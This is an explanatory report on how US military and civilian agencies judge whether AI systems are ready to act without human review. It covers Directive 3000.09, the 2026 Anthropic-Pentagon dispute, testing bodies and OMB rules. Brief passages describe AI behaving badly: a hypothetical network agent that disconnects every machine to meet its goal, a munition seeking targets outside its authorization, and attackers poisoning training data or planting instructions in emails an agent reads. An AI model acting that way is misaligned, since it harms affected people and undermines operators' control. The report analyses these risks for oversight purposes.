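# Judging whether an AI model is ready to act alone in high-stakes government work

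## What does it mean for an AI model to be ready to act alone?

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025) had a public dispute with Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models, were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". According to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*, the Pentagon's spokesman denied that it wanted weapons that operate without human involvement and asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful purposes".

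The dispute is one case of a general question about whether a system is ready to act without a person checking each decision. The same question comes up when a government lets software stop a benefit payment or shut down part of a network. Readiness means fitness for a particular task, in stated conditions, with a stated degree of supervision. Two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about readiness if one is thinking about how often the system errs and the other about who could stop it.

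### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on military autonomy usually place the person "in", "on" or "out of" a loop, meaning the cycle in which a machine senses something, selects an action and carries it out. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) gives the common meanings. With a human in the loop, the machine stops and waits for a person before going on. With a human on the loop, it goes ahead while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once it has started. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) matches these arrangements to the Pentagon's terms semi-autonomous, human-supervised and autonomous, in that order. US policy defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (attack) targets without further action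 by an operator.

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships carry as a last defence against missiles, can move between these positions. In manual mode, its computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, and an operator fires. In automatic mode, according to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), the computer does everything from detecting the missile to checking that the gun has destroyed it. Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote its policy on autonomous weapons, said in a March 2026 interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, that an operator can turn the algorithm on when too many missiles are coming in. The switch doesn't change the gun's accuracy, but the operator no longer decides whether to fire and can only halt the firing.

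That power can be weaker than it sounds. Scharre and Horowitz point out that people supervising defensive systems of this sort may be too slow to prevent the first mistaken engagement, and can only shut the system down afterwards. Their supervision would not have protected the crew of the first aircraft hit by mistake. So it makes sense to say that a system has full operational autonomy when it chooses and carries out consequential actions with nobody approving each one and nobody in a position to stop it in time. A few weapons are designed to work that way. The Israeli Harpy searches a wide area and dives on any enemy radar it detects, and whoever launched it doesn't know beforehand which radar that will be.

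In an invented civilian example, an AI agent (a model that can operate other software as well as write text) protects a government network by disconnecting infected computers. On a weekday, the agent flags a laptop as infected, and an analyst reviews the evidence before approving the disconnection. To avoid the delay, the agency could let the agent disconnect machines immediately and post a notice, so that the analyst can reverse any mistakes. On a weekend with nobody on shift, however, no one would read the notices until Monday. The software may be the same in all three situations. But if the agent wrongly disconnects a laptop, its owner loses an afternoon, while wrongly disconnecting a server that issues benefit payments could hurt thousands of people before anyone reads the notice.

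The main weakness of the loop terms is that they leave out the task. Scharre and Horowitz observe that a land mine and a toaster both use very simple switches, and both have humans out of the loop once somebody has set them going. They conclude that calling a machine "autonomous" is meaningless without naming the function it performs. The terms also don't indicate how good the machine is, since the official US definitions are based on the operator's role and not on technical sophistication, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) goes further and argues that the loop concept suited simple, linear systems but is no longer useful for complex ones.

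People also use the words inconsistently. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, treats the lack of an agreed meaning for "autonomous weapons" as a critical gap in the Pentagon's plans. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the policy's 2023 revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the policy, though many assume it requires one. Horowitz complained to Schneider that Anthropic had added to the confusion by talking of "fully autonomous weapons", because nobody knows what the phrase means. This is slightly unfair to Amodei, whose statement defines them as weapons that take humans out of the loop entirely and automate both selecting and engaging targets.

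### What "ready" runs together

If the agency asks whether it can leave its network agent alone at weekends, it is asking about at least five properties. The agent could have some of them without the others.

Capability is what an agent can do at its best, and reliability is how consistently it does it. A good demonstration is enough to show that an agent can spot an intrusion that a skilled analyst would spot. If it catches an intrusion on Tuesday but misses an identical one on Thursday, it is capable but unreliable. Capability may be enough when a person picks the best of several answers. But an agent working alone acts on its first answer, so the agency depends on its ordinary performance, including its errors.

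Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change or someone tries to disrupt it. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) gives the example of a target-recognition program that excels in clear weather but fails in fog, or against camouflage that an enemy has designed to fool it. The network agent might face a similar change when a new office opens with unfamiliar software. A high reliability score from last year's network is weak evidence of how well the agent would perform there.

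Alignment is the match between what the system pursues and what its operators want. Browne and Bailey ask whether a loitering munition (a weapon that circles an area looking for targets) would respect a no-strike zone or a cease-fire, or would go "creatively" looking for targets outside its authorization. In civilian work, an agent with the goal of keeping infected machines off the network could meet it perfectly by disconnecting every machine in the building. That agent would be capable, reliable in the narrow sense and even robust, but the agency would still have to switch it off. Making the agent more capable would not fix the problem and might make it worse.

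Security concerns whether an outsider can corrupt the system or take it over. An attacker might poison the data the model learns from, or plant instructions in an email that the agent will read. This overlaps with robustness, but while an agent that fails in unfamiliar conditions makes mistakes, an attacker who controls an agent can use all of its authority, which might include the power to isolate any computer in a ministry.

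Official language separates some of these. When the Department of Defense announced its revised weapons policy in 2023, it listed performance, capability, reliability, effectiveness and suitability as separate qualities a weapon must demonstrate under realistic conditions. A June 2026 White House memorandum calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", according to Small Wars Journal (2026). Being steerable and controllable is close to being aligned but not the same, because a system can obey every correction and still need far too many of them. Amodei's complaint also went beyond reliability. He doubted that such weapons, without proper oversight, could exercise the judgment of trained troops, and he wrote that the guardrails they need do not yet exist. Better test scores would resolve the concern about reliability but perhaps not the other two.

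### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a decision-maker's belief about a system, while trustworthiness is a property of the system: the degree to which it deserves that belief for a given job. People can trust a system more or less than it deserves. Browne and Bailey describe military operators who put blind faith in automation and others who reject its advice outright. They call trust that rests on evidence from testing "justified confidence."

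In the interview, Schneider gave a small example from his own use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which asks permission before it acts. After pressing the approval key over and over, he looked up a setting that grants permission automatically. It had been "totally fine so far", he told Horowitz. He had moved himself from in the loop to nearly out of it, based on a few weeks without trouble. Those weeks are some evidence that the agent can be trusted, but they cover only the tasks he happened to give it, and changing the setting did not make the agent more trustworthy.

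Horowitz thinks soldiers have good reason to keep the two together, because their lives depend on their weapons working. He is less confident about senior leaders, who do not go through the same training and procedures, and he worries more about them relying too heavily on AI advice than about a rogue swarm of drones. His argument about soldiers also assumes that somebody is collecting the information they need to judge whether a system deserves trust. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published the answers of 10 officials working on 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems operationally, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring theirs after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed,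 report shows* (2026). Ten projects is a small sample, and some were at an early stage, but a commander who is given an unmonitored system has no good way to notice when it stops deserving trust.

### Why a model cannot be ready by itself

Readiness depends on the whole system in which a model acts, so a developer can't establish it by grading the model alone. The system also includes sensors, other software, an interface, operators with more or less training, and some way to switch it off. A weakness in any of these can make the whole system fail.

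The task matters at least as much. Browne and Bailey say a 5% error rate may or may not be tolerable, depending on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. At that rate, a system that summarizes 200 intelligence reports produces ten bad summaries, which an analyst can catch by opening the originals, but a system that chooses 200 targets causes ten attacks on the wrong thing. If nobody opens the originals and the summaries feed a target list, the summary errors become targeting errors. The Pentagon already sets authority by task in its own programming work. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, under rules that took effect in September 2026, developers may use AI to write code but must treat the result as unverified, and a person must approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety.

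Whether a model is ready to act alone can depend on the setting, even when the task and the error rates stay the same. Suppose the network agent catches every infected computer and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. On a quiet weekend, when 10 machines out of 10,000 are infected, it disconnects those 10 and about 100 clean ones, so roughly nine in ten of its actions are mistakes. During a mass attack, when 2,000 machines are infected, it disconnects all of them and 80 clean ones, so about one action in 26 is a mistake. An agency could sensibly let the agent act alone during the attack and require an analyst's approval the rest of the time. This assumes that the attackers, who would certainly try to raise the error rates, have not found a way to do so.

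Readiness can also be judged against what the system would replace. Horowitz calls an autonomous weapon "ready for prime time" when it is as good as or better than existing weapons, and he finds the ethical case against it unpersuasive if it hits the right target more often than a tired 18-year-old would, so long as a human remains responsible for its use. This standard has the merit of not requiring machines to be perfect when humans aren't. But Browne and Bailey stress that AI failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate, so a system could do better on average than the 18-year-old and still fail badly in a situation that no human would have found confusing.

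### Target recognition and general-purpose models

Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) lists the Phalanx, the Navy's Aegis, the Army's Patriot and Harpy-type munitions as systems that can already select and engage targets under defined conditions. Horowitz estimates that about 40 militaries have such weapons. Their software is mostly what he calls "good old-fashioned AI", fixed rules that give the same output for the same input. A newer kind of weapon carries an image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories. The weapon flies to an area and checks whether an object there is, say, a Russian tank. If it is not, the weapon moves on to the next object. Some Ukrainian drones can finish an attack in a similar way when jamming cuts the pilot's link in the last kilometre.

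The 2026 dispute, by contrast, concerned Claude, a large language model. It is a general-purpose system that takes in text and produces text, and it can send instructions to other software if connected to it. Amodei said the Pentagon already used Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things. The Congressional Research Service reported that, as of April 2026, the Pentagon was not publicly known to be using Claude or any other frontier model in an autonomous weapon. Horowitz called Anthropic's objection theoretical, since it concerned a request the Pentagon might someday make, but he agreed with the company that language models were not ready for use in autonomous weapons.

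The difference matters for judging readiness mostly because it affects testing. A tank classifier only has to identify tanks, so testers can show it thousands of images, including some taken in snow and at dusk, and count the errors. A language model doing a staff officer's work has to handle questions that nobody listed in advance, and many of its answers are neither plainly right nor plainly wrong. Horowitz considers it an open problem how the military should test and evaluate such models for safety-critical uses. The Phalanx's long service therefore supports the claim that machines can be fit to fire by themselves in some conditions, but it is very little evidence about Claude.

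One proposed dividing line is where the model runs. Horowitz argues that an autonomous weapon generally has no data link, so a model that exists only in a remote data centre cannot power one. He accepts that the same model could still plan and direct operations from there. This leaves open the case where a language model at a headquarters assigns targets to drones, and each drone uses its own small classifier for the final approach. The drones might pass every test as narrow systems even though the language model, which no one knows how to test, makes the most consequential choice.

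### Technology readiness levels

Defence buyers have a formal scale for readiness, called technology readiness levels (TRLs). At level 1, the lowest, researchers have observed the basic principles. At level 7, a prototype has worked in operational conditions. At level 9, the highest, the actual system has been proven in its operational environment. The scale gives officials a common way to describe how far along a new radar or engine is in its development.

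Browne, an Air Force test pilot, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, argue that the technology readiness level scale is incomplete for assessing AI. Its designers had hardware in mind. Mechanical systems tend to fail in predictable, repeatable ways, so a successful field demonstration is good evidence of how they will perform later. An AI system can reach level 7 and still fail on the first input unlike its training data, and it may need thousands of simulated sorties before the results are informative. The scale also doesn't account for the quality of the training data or whether operators understand the system, so a program office could call a component ready because it fits the aircraft and runs.

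They propose five gates instead of a single ladder. The first three are alignment with commanders' intent, confidence justified by testing, and governance, which covers monitoring, accountability and a way to shut the system down. The fourth is suitable data, so a drone whose vision model was trained only on summer images would score low for winter operations. The fifth is human readiness, meaning that operators have the training and procedures to use the system properly. Passing all five corresponds to TRL 9. In some cases, they would accept a partial pass to meet an urgent need, provided the shortfall is recorded.

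Browne and Bailey's criticism of TRLs is stronger than their proposed replacement. They argue that their framework is feasible because suitable tools exist, but they have not used it to score a real weapon. They discuss poisoned data and hostile inputs, but the framework has no separate gate for security. They would hold back a system that fabricates 10% of its answers in trials and would document a remaining 1% of unexplained errors, but they let whoever judges the mission decide where to draw the line between the two. They also limit the framework to narrow AI working under human supervision, so it does not cover the use that Amodei and the Pentagon argued about.

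The Pentagon's newer programs still rely on demonstration. Project Agincourt, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set up in September 2026 to speed the adoption of autonomous systems, will expand or cut them based on how they perform in competitions, exercises and combat. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* quotes an October letter in which two officials wrote that the project's new systems "will not be declared ready on paper". The officials expect commanders in the Pacific and in Europe to choose different mixes of equipment, which fits the idea that readiness depends on the setting. But success in combat is roughly what TRL 9 already records, and a drone that worked over one battlefield may meet conditions over the next that its training data never covered.

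## What does the US military require before a system may act alone?

The US military's requirements for autonomous weapons are mostly in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that Ashton Carter signed as deputy defense secretary in November 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets requirements for a weapon's design and testing and names the officials who must approve it. Horowitz told reporters when this version came out that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", as Breaking Defense (2023) quoted him. A general-purpose model that analyses intelligence or writes software enters military service through a different process, which deals mainly with security.

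### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The directive mainly distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. So if an operator sends a drone after a column of tanks visible on video, the drone is semi-autonomous, even if it steers itself and times its own attack. If the operator sends the same drone into a valley to attack any T-72 it finds there, the drone is autonomous. It is still autonomous if a supervisor can stop it, because the directive includes operator-supervised weapons in that category.

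How a crew uses a weapon can also determine whether it counts as semi-autonomous. A homing missile that finds its target after launch is semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that maximize the chance that its seeker will detect only the targets they chose. It would be hard to call the same missile semi-autonomous if the crew fired it into a crowded area without following those procedures.

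The directive excludes several things, including cyber weapons, unarmed vehicles, mines and any autonomous system that is not a weapon system. It would not cover the agent that disconnects infected computers. It probably would not cover a language model that assigns targets to drones from a headquarters either, if officials treat the model as planning software rather than part of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat a software-driven kill chain (the steps from finding a target to striking it) as a weapon system in its own right and update its definitions to match.

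### Human judgment and realistic testing

The directive requires every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing the area, the hours and the kind of target before launching the weapon. This flexibility is useful because a gun defending a ship from missiles needs a different amount of supervision than a drone over a city. But two officials can interpret the phrase differently, and they cannot settle the disagreement by testing the weapon.

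Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argues in Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) that people can exercise such judgment only if they understand a system's operating boundaries, which takes rigorous testing and training. On this reading, if a drone confuses buses with missile launchers at dusk, a commander who launches it at dusk without knowing this is not really exercising judgment.

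Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who is adapting to it. It must also show that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else break off or ask an operator for more input. Testers must look for unexpected behavior, probe the software for cyber weaknesses and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the algorithms on new data. After the first round of operational testing, any change requires more testing to make sure it has not damaged critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that would make earlier test results unreliable.

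NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the directive has no specific testing protocols for AI. That is fair, although the directive does discuss AI testing in general terms. The retesting rules are a bigger problem for language models. They rely on engineers being able to list a system's operating states, such as searching, tracking and firing, and map how it moves between them. No one can write a similar list for a language model, and a new version could answer almost any question differently. A strict reader of the directive might conclude that a weapon containing such a model needs full retesting after every update.

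### Two reviews by senior officials

Most weapons that select their own targets need approval twice. Before formal development begins, three people must agree: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest military officer. Before operational use, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the research official's place. A working group of civilian and military staff advises them. In the first review, the officials mainly judge whether the plans are sound, and in the second, whether the finished weapon meets them.

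| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise it | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls and the training let them exercise it |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes their likelihood and consequences | Protections are in place, with monitoring for changes that could cause failures |
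| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability to a "sufficient standard" | Tests have assessed reliability in realistic conditions and shown that engineers can correct bad behavior quickly |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

For a hypothetical drone that searches for enemy air-defence radars, officials at the first review would check, among other things, that its targeting logic accounts for the radar at a civilian airport. By the second review, they should have test results. The directive's wording here is loose. It requires the tests to have "assessed" the drone's reliability but leaves the three officials to decide whether the result is good enough.

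An approval covers only the version and use that the officials reviewed. Giving the drone new recognition software later, or moving it from open desert to a city, would require both approvals again if the change was substantial. This is one of the directive's strengths, but someone has to decide whether a change is substantial, and people running a program on a tight schedule have a reason to decide that it isn't.

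There is little public evidence of how strict the reviews are. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the process. When campaigners asked about this at a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Hardly any weapon may have needed a review in those years, or the department may have kept the reviews secret. Either way, outsiders have no record of approvals and refusals from which to infer the standard.

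### Exemptions and waivers

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior reviews. Supervised weapons are also exempt if they fire only at objects, not people, and defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or overwhelming attacks. The Phalanx gun is therefore exempt when it shoots down missiles. The directive also exempts supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from attack by equipment, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment. Officials must document each decision that a weapon is exempt, and exempt weapons must still meet the general rules on design and testing.

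The defensive exemptions depend heavily on supervision. The directive defines a supervised weapon as one that operators can stop before it does unacceptable damage. Scharre and Horowitz had warned that operators of such weapons may be too slow to prevent the first mistaken engagement, so whether a weapon meets the definition depends on how much damage one mistake can do.

Any of the four officials involved in the reviews can ask the deputy defense secretary to waive them in cases of "urgent military need". The one-sentence provision does not define urgency or set a time limit. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, from AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies, reproduces a bill section that would write notification requirements for these waivers into federal law. Notification would show how often the department skips the reviews, but would not restrict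 when it can skip them.

### No numerical error rate

The directive sets no maximum error rate. Its central aim is to minimize the probability and consequences of failures, which under the glossary's definition means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. The directive doesn't specify what level is acceptable. The definition does rule out achieving the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets," which is sensible because a weapon that never fires is useless.

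The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons, but it gives no thresholds or deadline. The same official must oversee "concrete, testable requirements" for all the non-AI parts of a weapon. For AI, the directive calls for concrete requirements that implement the department's ethical principles, one of which is reliability, and leaves guidance on test practices to the chief digital and AI officer.

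A single acceptable error rate for every weapon would make little sense, because the harm a mistake can do varies so much between tasks. The directive therefore requires more testing where the potential consequences are worse. Individual programs can also write their own error rates into their requirements, and some of those may be classified. But because the common rule has no numbers, one program could accept one mistaken attack in 50 while another, building a similar weapon, accepts only one in 1,000. Both could truthfully report that they had reduced failures to an acceptable level.

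### The June 2026 memorandum

President Trump ordered a new version of the directive on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The department had until September 3 to issue it and must review it every year afterwards. According to CSIS, the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. No new version appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 text still seems to be the best guide to the rules.

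The memorandum applies to the intelligence agencies and other national security bodies as well as the Pentagon. It defines reliability as a system's ability to "perform as required, without failure, under given conditions." Its definition of robustness also covers conditions beyond those the builders intended. Steerability concerns shaping a system's internal behavior towards given objectives, and controllability means being able to monitor the system and take corrective action. These definitions cover most of the properties an agency would need to check before leaving a model alone, but they include no pass marks. Every real system fails sometimes, so an agency would have to replace "without failure" with an acceptable failure rate before it could test for reliability.

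The memorandum also ordered the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence to submit standard methods for testing AI within 120 days. It called for plans for an AI test range and a separate policy on governing AI in national security systems. At the same time, it told agencies to make the most advanced commercial models broadly available "without delay" and to remove unnecessary barriers to deployment. The test methods and a faster process for buying new models were both due in early October, so an agency that met both deadlines would have had the faster process in place just as the test methods went to White House officials for review.

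Trump's national security AI memorandum keeps responsibility for AI with commanders and agency heads. Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, contrast this with giving the job to external regulators. The memorandum also requires that suppliers be unable to disable or materially change, without government approval, an AI system that forces depend on. That would protect a unit from losing its software during an operation, but it does not ensure that the software is fit for the operation.

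### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

In April, two months before the memorandum, the Pentagon approved a revised doctrine for choosing targets but did not announce it. NDTV published Bloomberg's account, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, in June. The doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop, with a person initiating each action, and says the future will include "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring." It also says the speed of future wars and adversaries' progress may require "completely autonomous systems".

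These passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting and do not authorize any particular weapon. A new weapon that selected its own targets would still have to go through Directive 3000.09. The doctrine also acknowledges that relying exclusively on AI raises serious moral and legal dilemmas. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Russian summary of the same reporting, Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, adds that the doctrine tells forces to avoid depending too much on AI output without human oversight.

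A Pentagon official asked about the doctrine said that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". The reply describes the present, so it doesn't contradict a chapter about the future. It is harder to reconcile with the Phalanx, which selects and strikes targets on its own in automatic mode. The statement may be much narrower than it sounds. The official may have meant only newer, learning-based AI and not the fixed rules that older weapons follow, or may not have considered shooting down a missile a critical decision.

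### Who does the testing

The military services run most tests of their own weapons. The office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, sits above them as the Pentagon's independent authority on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. Under Directive 3000.09, it oversees the standards for operational tests of autonomous weapons and approves the test plans of major programs and any others on its oversight list. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, roughly half its previous staff.

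The test office oversees few fast-moving programs. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* describes a June 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) of programs on a streamlined path that skips some of the usual buying steps. The test office received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand its oversight of these programs, but in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of about 110. Many of the programs don't involve autonomy, and the directive requires proper testing whether or not a weapon is on the list. For the roughly 95 programs not on the list, however, the organization that wants the weapon also judges the test.

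The chief digital and AI office is responsible for issuing guidance on how to test AI in weapons. It reported to the deputy defense secretary until August 2025, when the department put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of it, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office has since been renamed the Super Intelligence Office and that its website now names only its head and his deputy. The rules did not change with the name.

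Within that office, the Responsible AI Division is supposed to build trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. Military Times reports that the division had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026, and that officials did not expect to fill the rest during the reorganization. Of 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI, 29 were incomplete in April. The council that coordinates the work did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025. These gaps suggest that a program manager looking for advice may have trouble finding somebody to ask. They do not show that any particular weapon was poorly tested, because the services are responsible for much of the plan. In the GAO's survey of 10 projects, four officials said their project's requirements did not align with the department's responsible-AI tenets, according to KJZZ.

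The Pentagon accepted the GAO's recommendations on staffing and on a charter for the council, but Hegseth's own priorities favor speed. In a January speech quoted by KJZZ, he described military AI as a race in which the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the impacts of imperfect alignment". If he is right about the race, lengthy testing carries a military risk as well as a benefit. His argument would be easier to weigh if the department had estimated how large those impacts might be.

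New organizations are taking over part of the testing of autonomous systems. Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported in July that Hegseth had created a portfolio manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leaders. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* expects that manager to handle testing during development, and a new joint task force to handle operational testing, training and deployment. If testers work close to the troops who will use a drone, the manufacturer can start fixing a fault the same day they find it. But a task force that both tests and deploys drones will find it awkward to report that they are not ready.

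The Pentagon wants to unite its drone efforts under a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a November 30 memo that schedules the command's initial operations for October 1, 2027. The department is to consult Congress on the command's powers before the end of December, and it plans to send the president its choice of commander by January 7. If Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary can delegate existing authorities, according to the memo.

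A Senate committee's defense bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority, according to National Law Review. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* describes congressional support for the plan as uncertain. Directive 3000.09 applies to every combatant command, so a new one would still be subject to the senior reviews, but it could run the tests that the reviewers rely on.

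The Pentagon also requires officials who approve counter-drone systems to treat delay as an operational risk and to reuse earlier test data for comparable decisions, according to a release reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*. Officials can grant temporary approval when testing indicates that the risk is low or manageable, and anyone who refuses a request must document the reason. There is a good case for these rules when drones are flying over bases and the equipment has already passed its tests. The weak point is judging which decisions are comparable, because a jammer with excellent results at a remote base might cause trouble next to an airport.

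### How a general-purpose model gets onto a military network

Before software can run on a Pentagon network, an official must normally make a formal decision to accept the security risk, called an "authority to operate". Reviewers assess whether the software could expose the network or leak secrets by checking, for example, who can log in, where data goes and whether the system keeps records of its use. A language model could pass this review and still produce false information, such as an invented map reference.

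The conditions for AI programming tools have the same emphasis. MeriTalk reports that tools for the department's proprietary software need explicit approval through its cybersecurity process. Suppliers must guarantee by contract that they will not share government data or use it to train outside models, and they must let officials audit how people use the tools. These conditions make a tool safer to have on the network, but they don't measure how often its code is wrong.

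Cloud providers and the Pentagon also evaluate each new Claude model, according to court records from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Checking every version is worthwhile because an update can break something that used to work, and because it means the government does not have to take the developer's word for a model's quality. The June memorandum also bans suppliers from changing a model without approval, which helps because an evaluation is of little use if the model changes afterwards. But a general evaluation of Claude cannot establish that it is ready for a particular job.

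### The August 2026 software instruction

The Pentagon's rules for AI-written code deal with unreliability more directly. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, signed them on August 31. The rules treat AI-written code as unverified, so developers must review it at least about as rigorously as human-written code, looking for security holes, logical errors, subtle bugs and safety risks. MeriTalk adds that developers remain fully accountable for the result and must record the models and versions they used.

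The department treats AI-written code and autonomous weapons differently. It assumes that any code might be wrong and has people check it before use, but it tests an autonomous weapon as a whole system in advance and then lets it act without a check on each decision. Combining these methods can produce an odd result. If an AI tool rewrites the part of a drone's software that distinguishes tanks from tractors, a person has to approve the change because it affects safety. Once the drone has passed its own reviews, it can use that software to decide whether a real object is a tank or a tractor without anyone approving the decision.

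The difference has a practical reason. A reviewer can take a day to check code and can run it to see what happens, while a missile defence must respond within seconds. But not all military work is so urgent. A model that drafts a plan for next week's operation is much more like the programmer's tool than like the Phalanx, and its users could treat each draft as unverified without losing much time.

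### The British rules

Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, dates from November 2024 and covers AI across the ministry, so planning software and network defence come under the same rules as a missile. This avoids the American problem of having to decide whether a targeting model is a weapon before knowing which rules apply. The directive follows a system from the first plans to retirement and makes named senior officers accountable for responsible AI in their parts of the ministry. The two countries' policies are more alike on human control. British policy calls for "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that select and attack targets, and commanders would have to interpret that phrase much as American ones interpret "appropriate levels of human judgment".

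## What must civilian agencies show before AI decides without review?

The main rule for US civilian agencies using AI to make or shape important decisions is memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, issued it in April 2025. It tells agencies to adopt AI faster and cut needless bureaucracy, but it also sets minimum practices for "high-impact" uses and orders agencies to stop any such use that falls short. An agency can let AI act without a person approving each decision if it has tested the system, assessed the risks and had an official sign to accept them.

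### What counts as high-impact

A use is high-impact when the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a significant effect on, for example, civil rights, access to government services, health or critical infrastructure. The memo lists 15 kinds of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including identifying criminal suspects, diagnosing patients, deciding whether someone keeps a benefit and detecting fraud against government services. The network agent that can disconnect a benefits server would probably count, because its actions affect access to a government service.

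Under the memo, a use can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees it. But the human's role still matters because of the phrase "principal basis". Suppose an AI system scores a benefit claim, and a caseworker reads the score, glances at the file and denies the claim. The agency could plausibly say that either the score or the caseworker's judgment was the principal basis. An official can also rule that a use on the list is not high-impact, if the official documents the decision for the agency's chief AI officer.

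In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution calls the definition "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, says it would be much easier to determine whether AI plays any part in a decision. That test would be harder to evade, but it would also cover trivial uses, such as a search tool that finds the right form.

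The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring, gave agencies a more practical test in August 2026. According to MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring*, OPM generally does not consider AI a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the underlying record and bases the decision on it. If officials just ratify the AI's output, the use is high-impact. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM expects AI that helps evaluate applicants usually won't be high-impact. Whether that holds depends on how officials behave when they are busy. A hiring official who gets through 300 AI summaries in a morning has probably just ratified them, even if the paperwork records an independent review.

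### The minimum practices

Before using a high-impact system, an agency must test it in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If the supplier will not share the model or its data, the agency can send the system queries and study the answers. The agency must also write an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, its effects on privacy and civil rights, and whether the data are fit for the purpose. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system must review the assessment, and the person accepting the risk must sign it.

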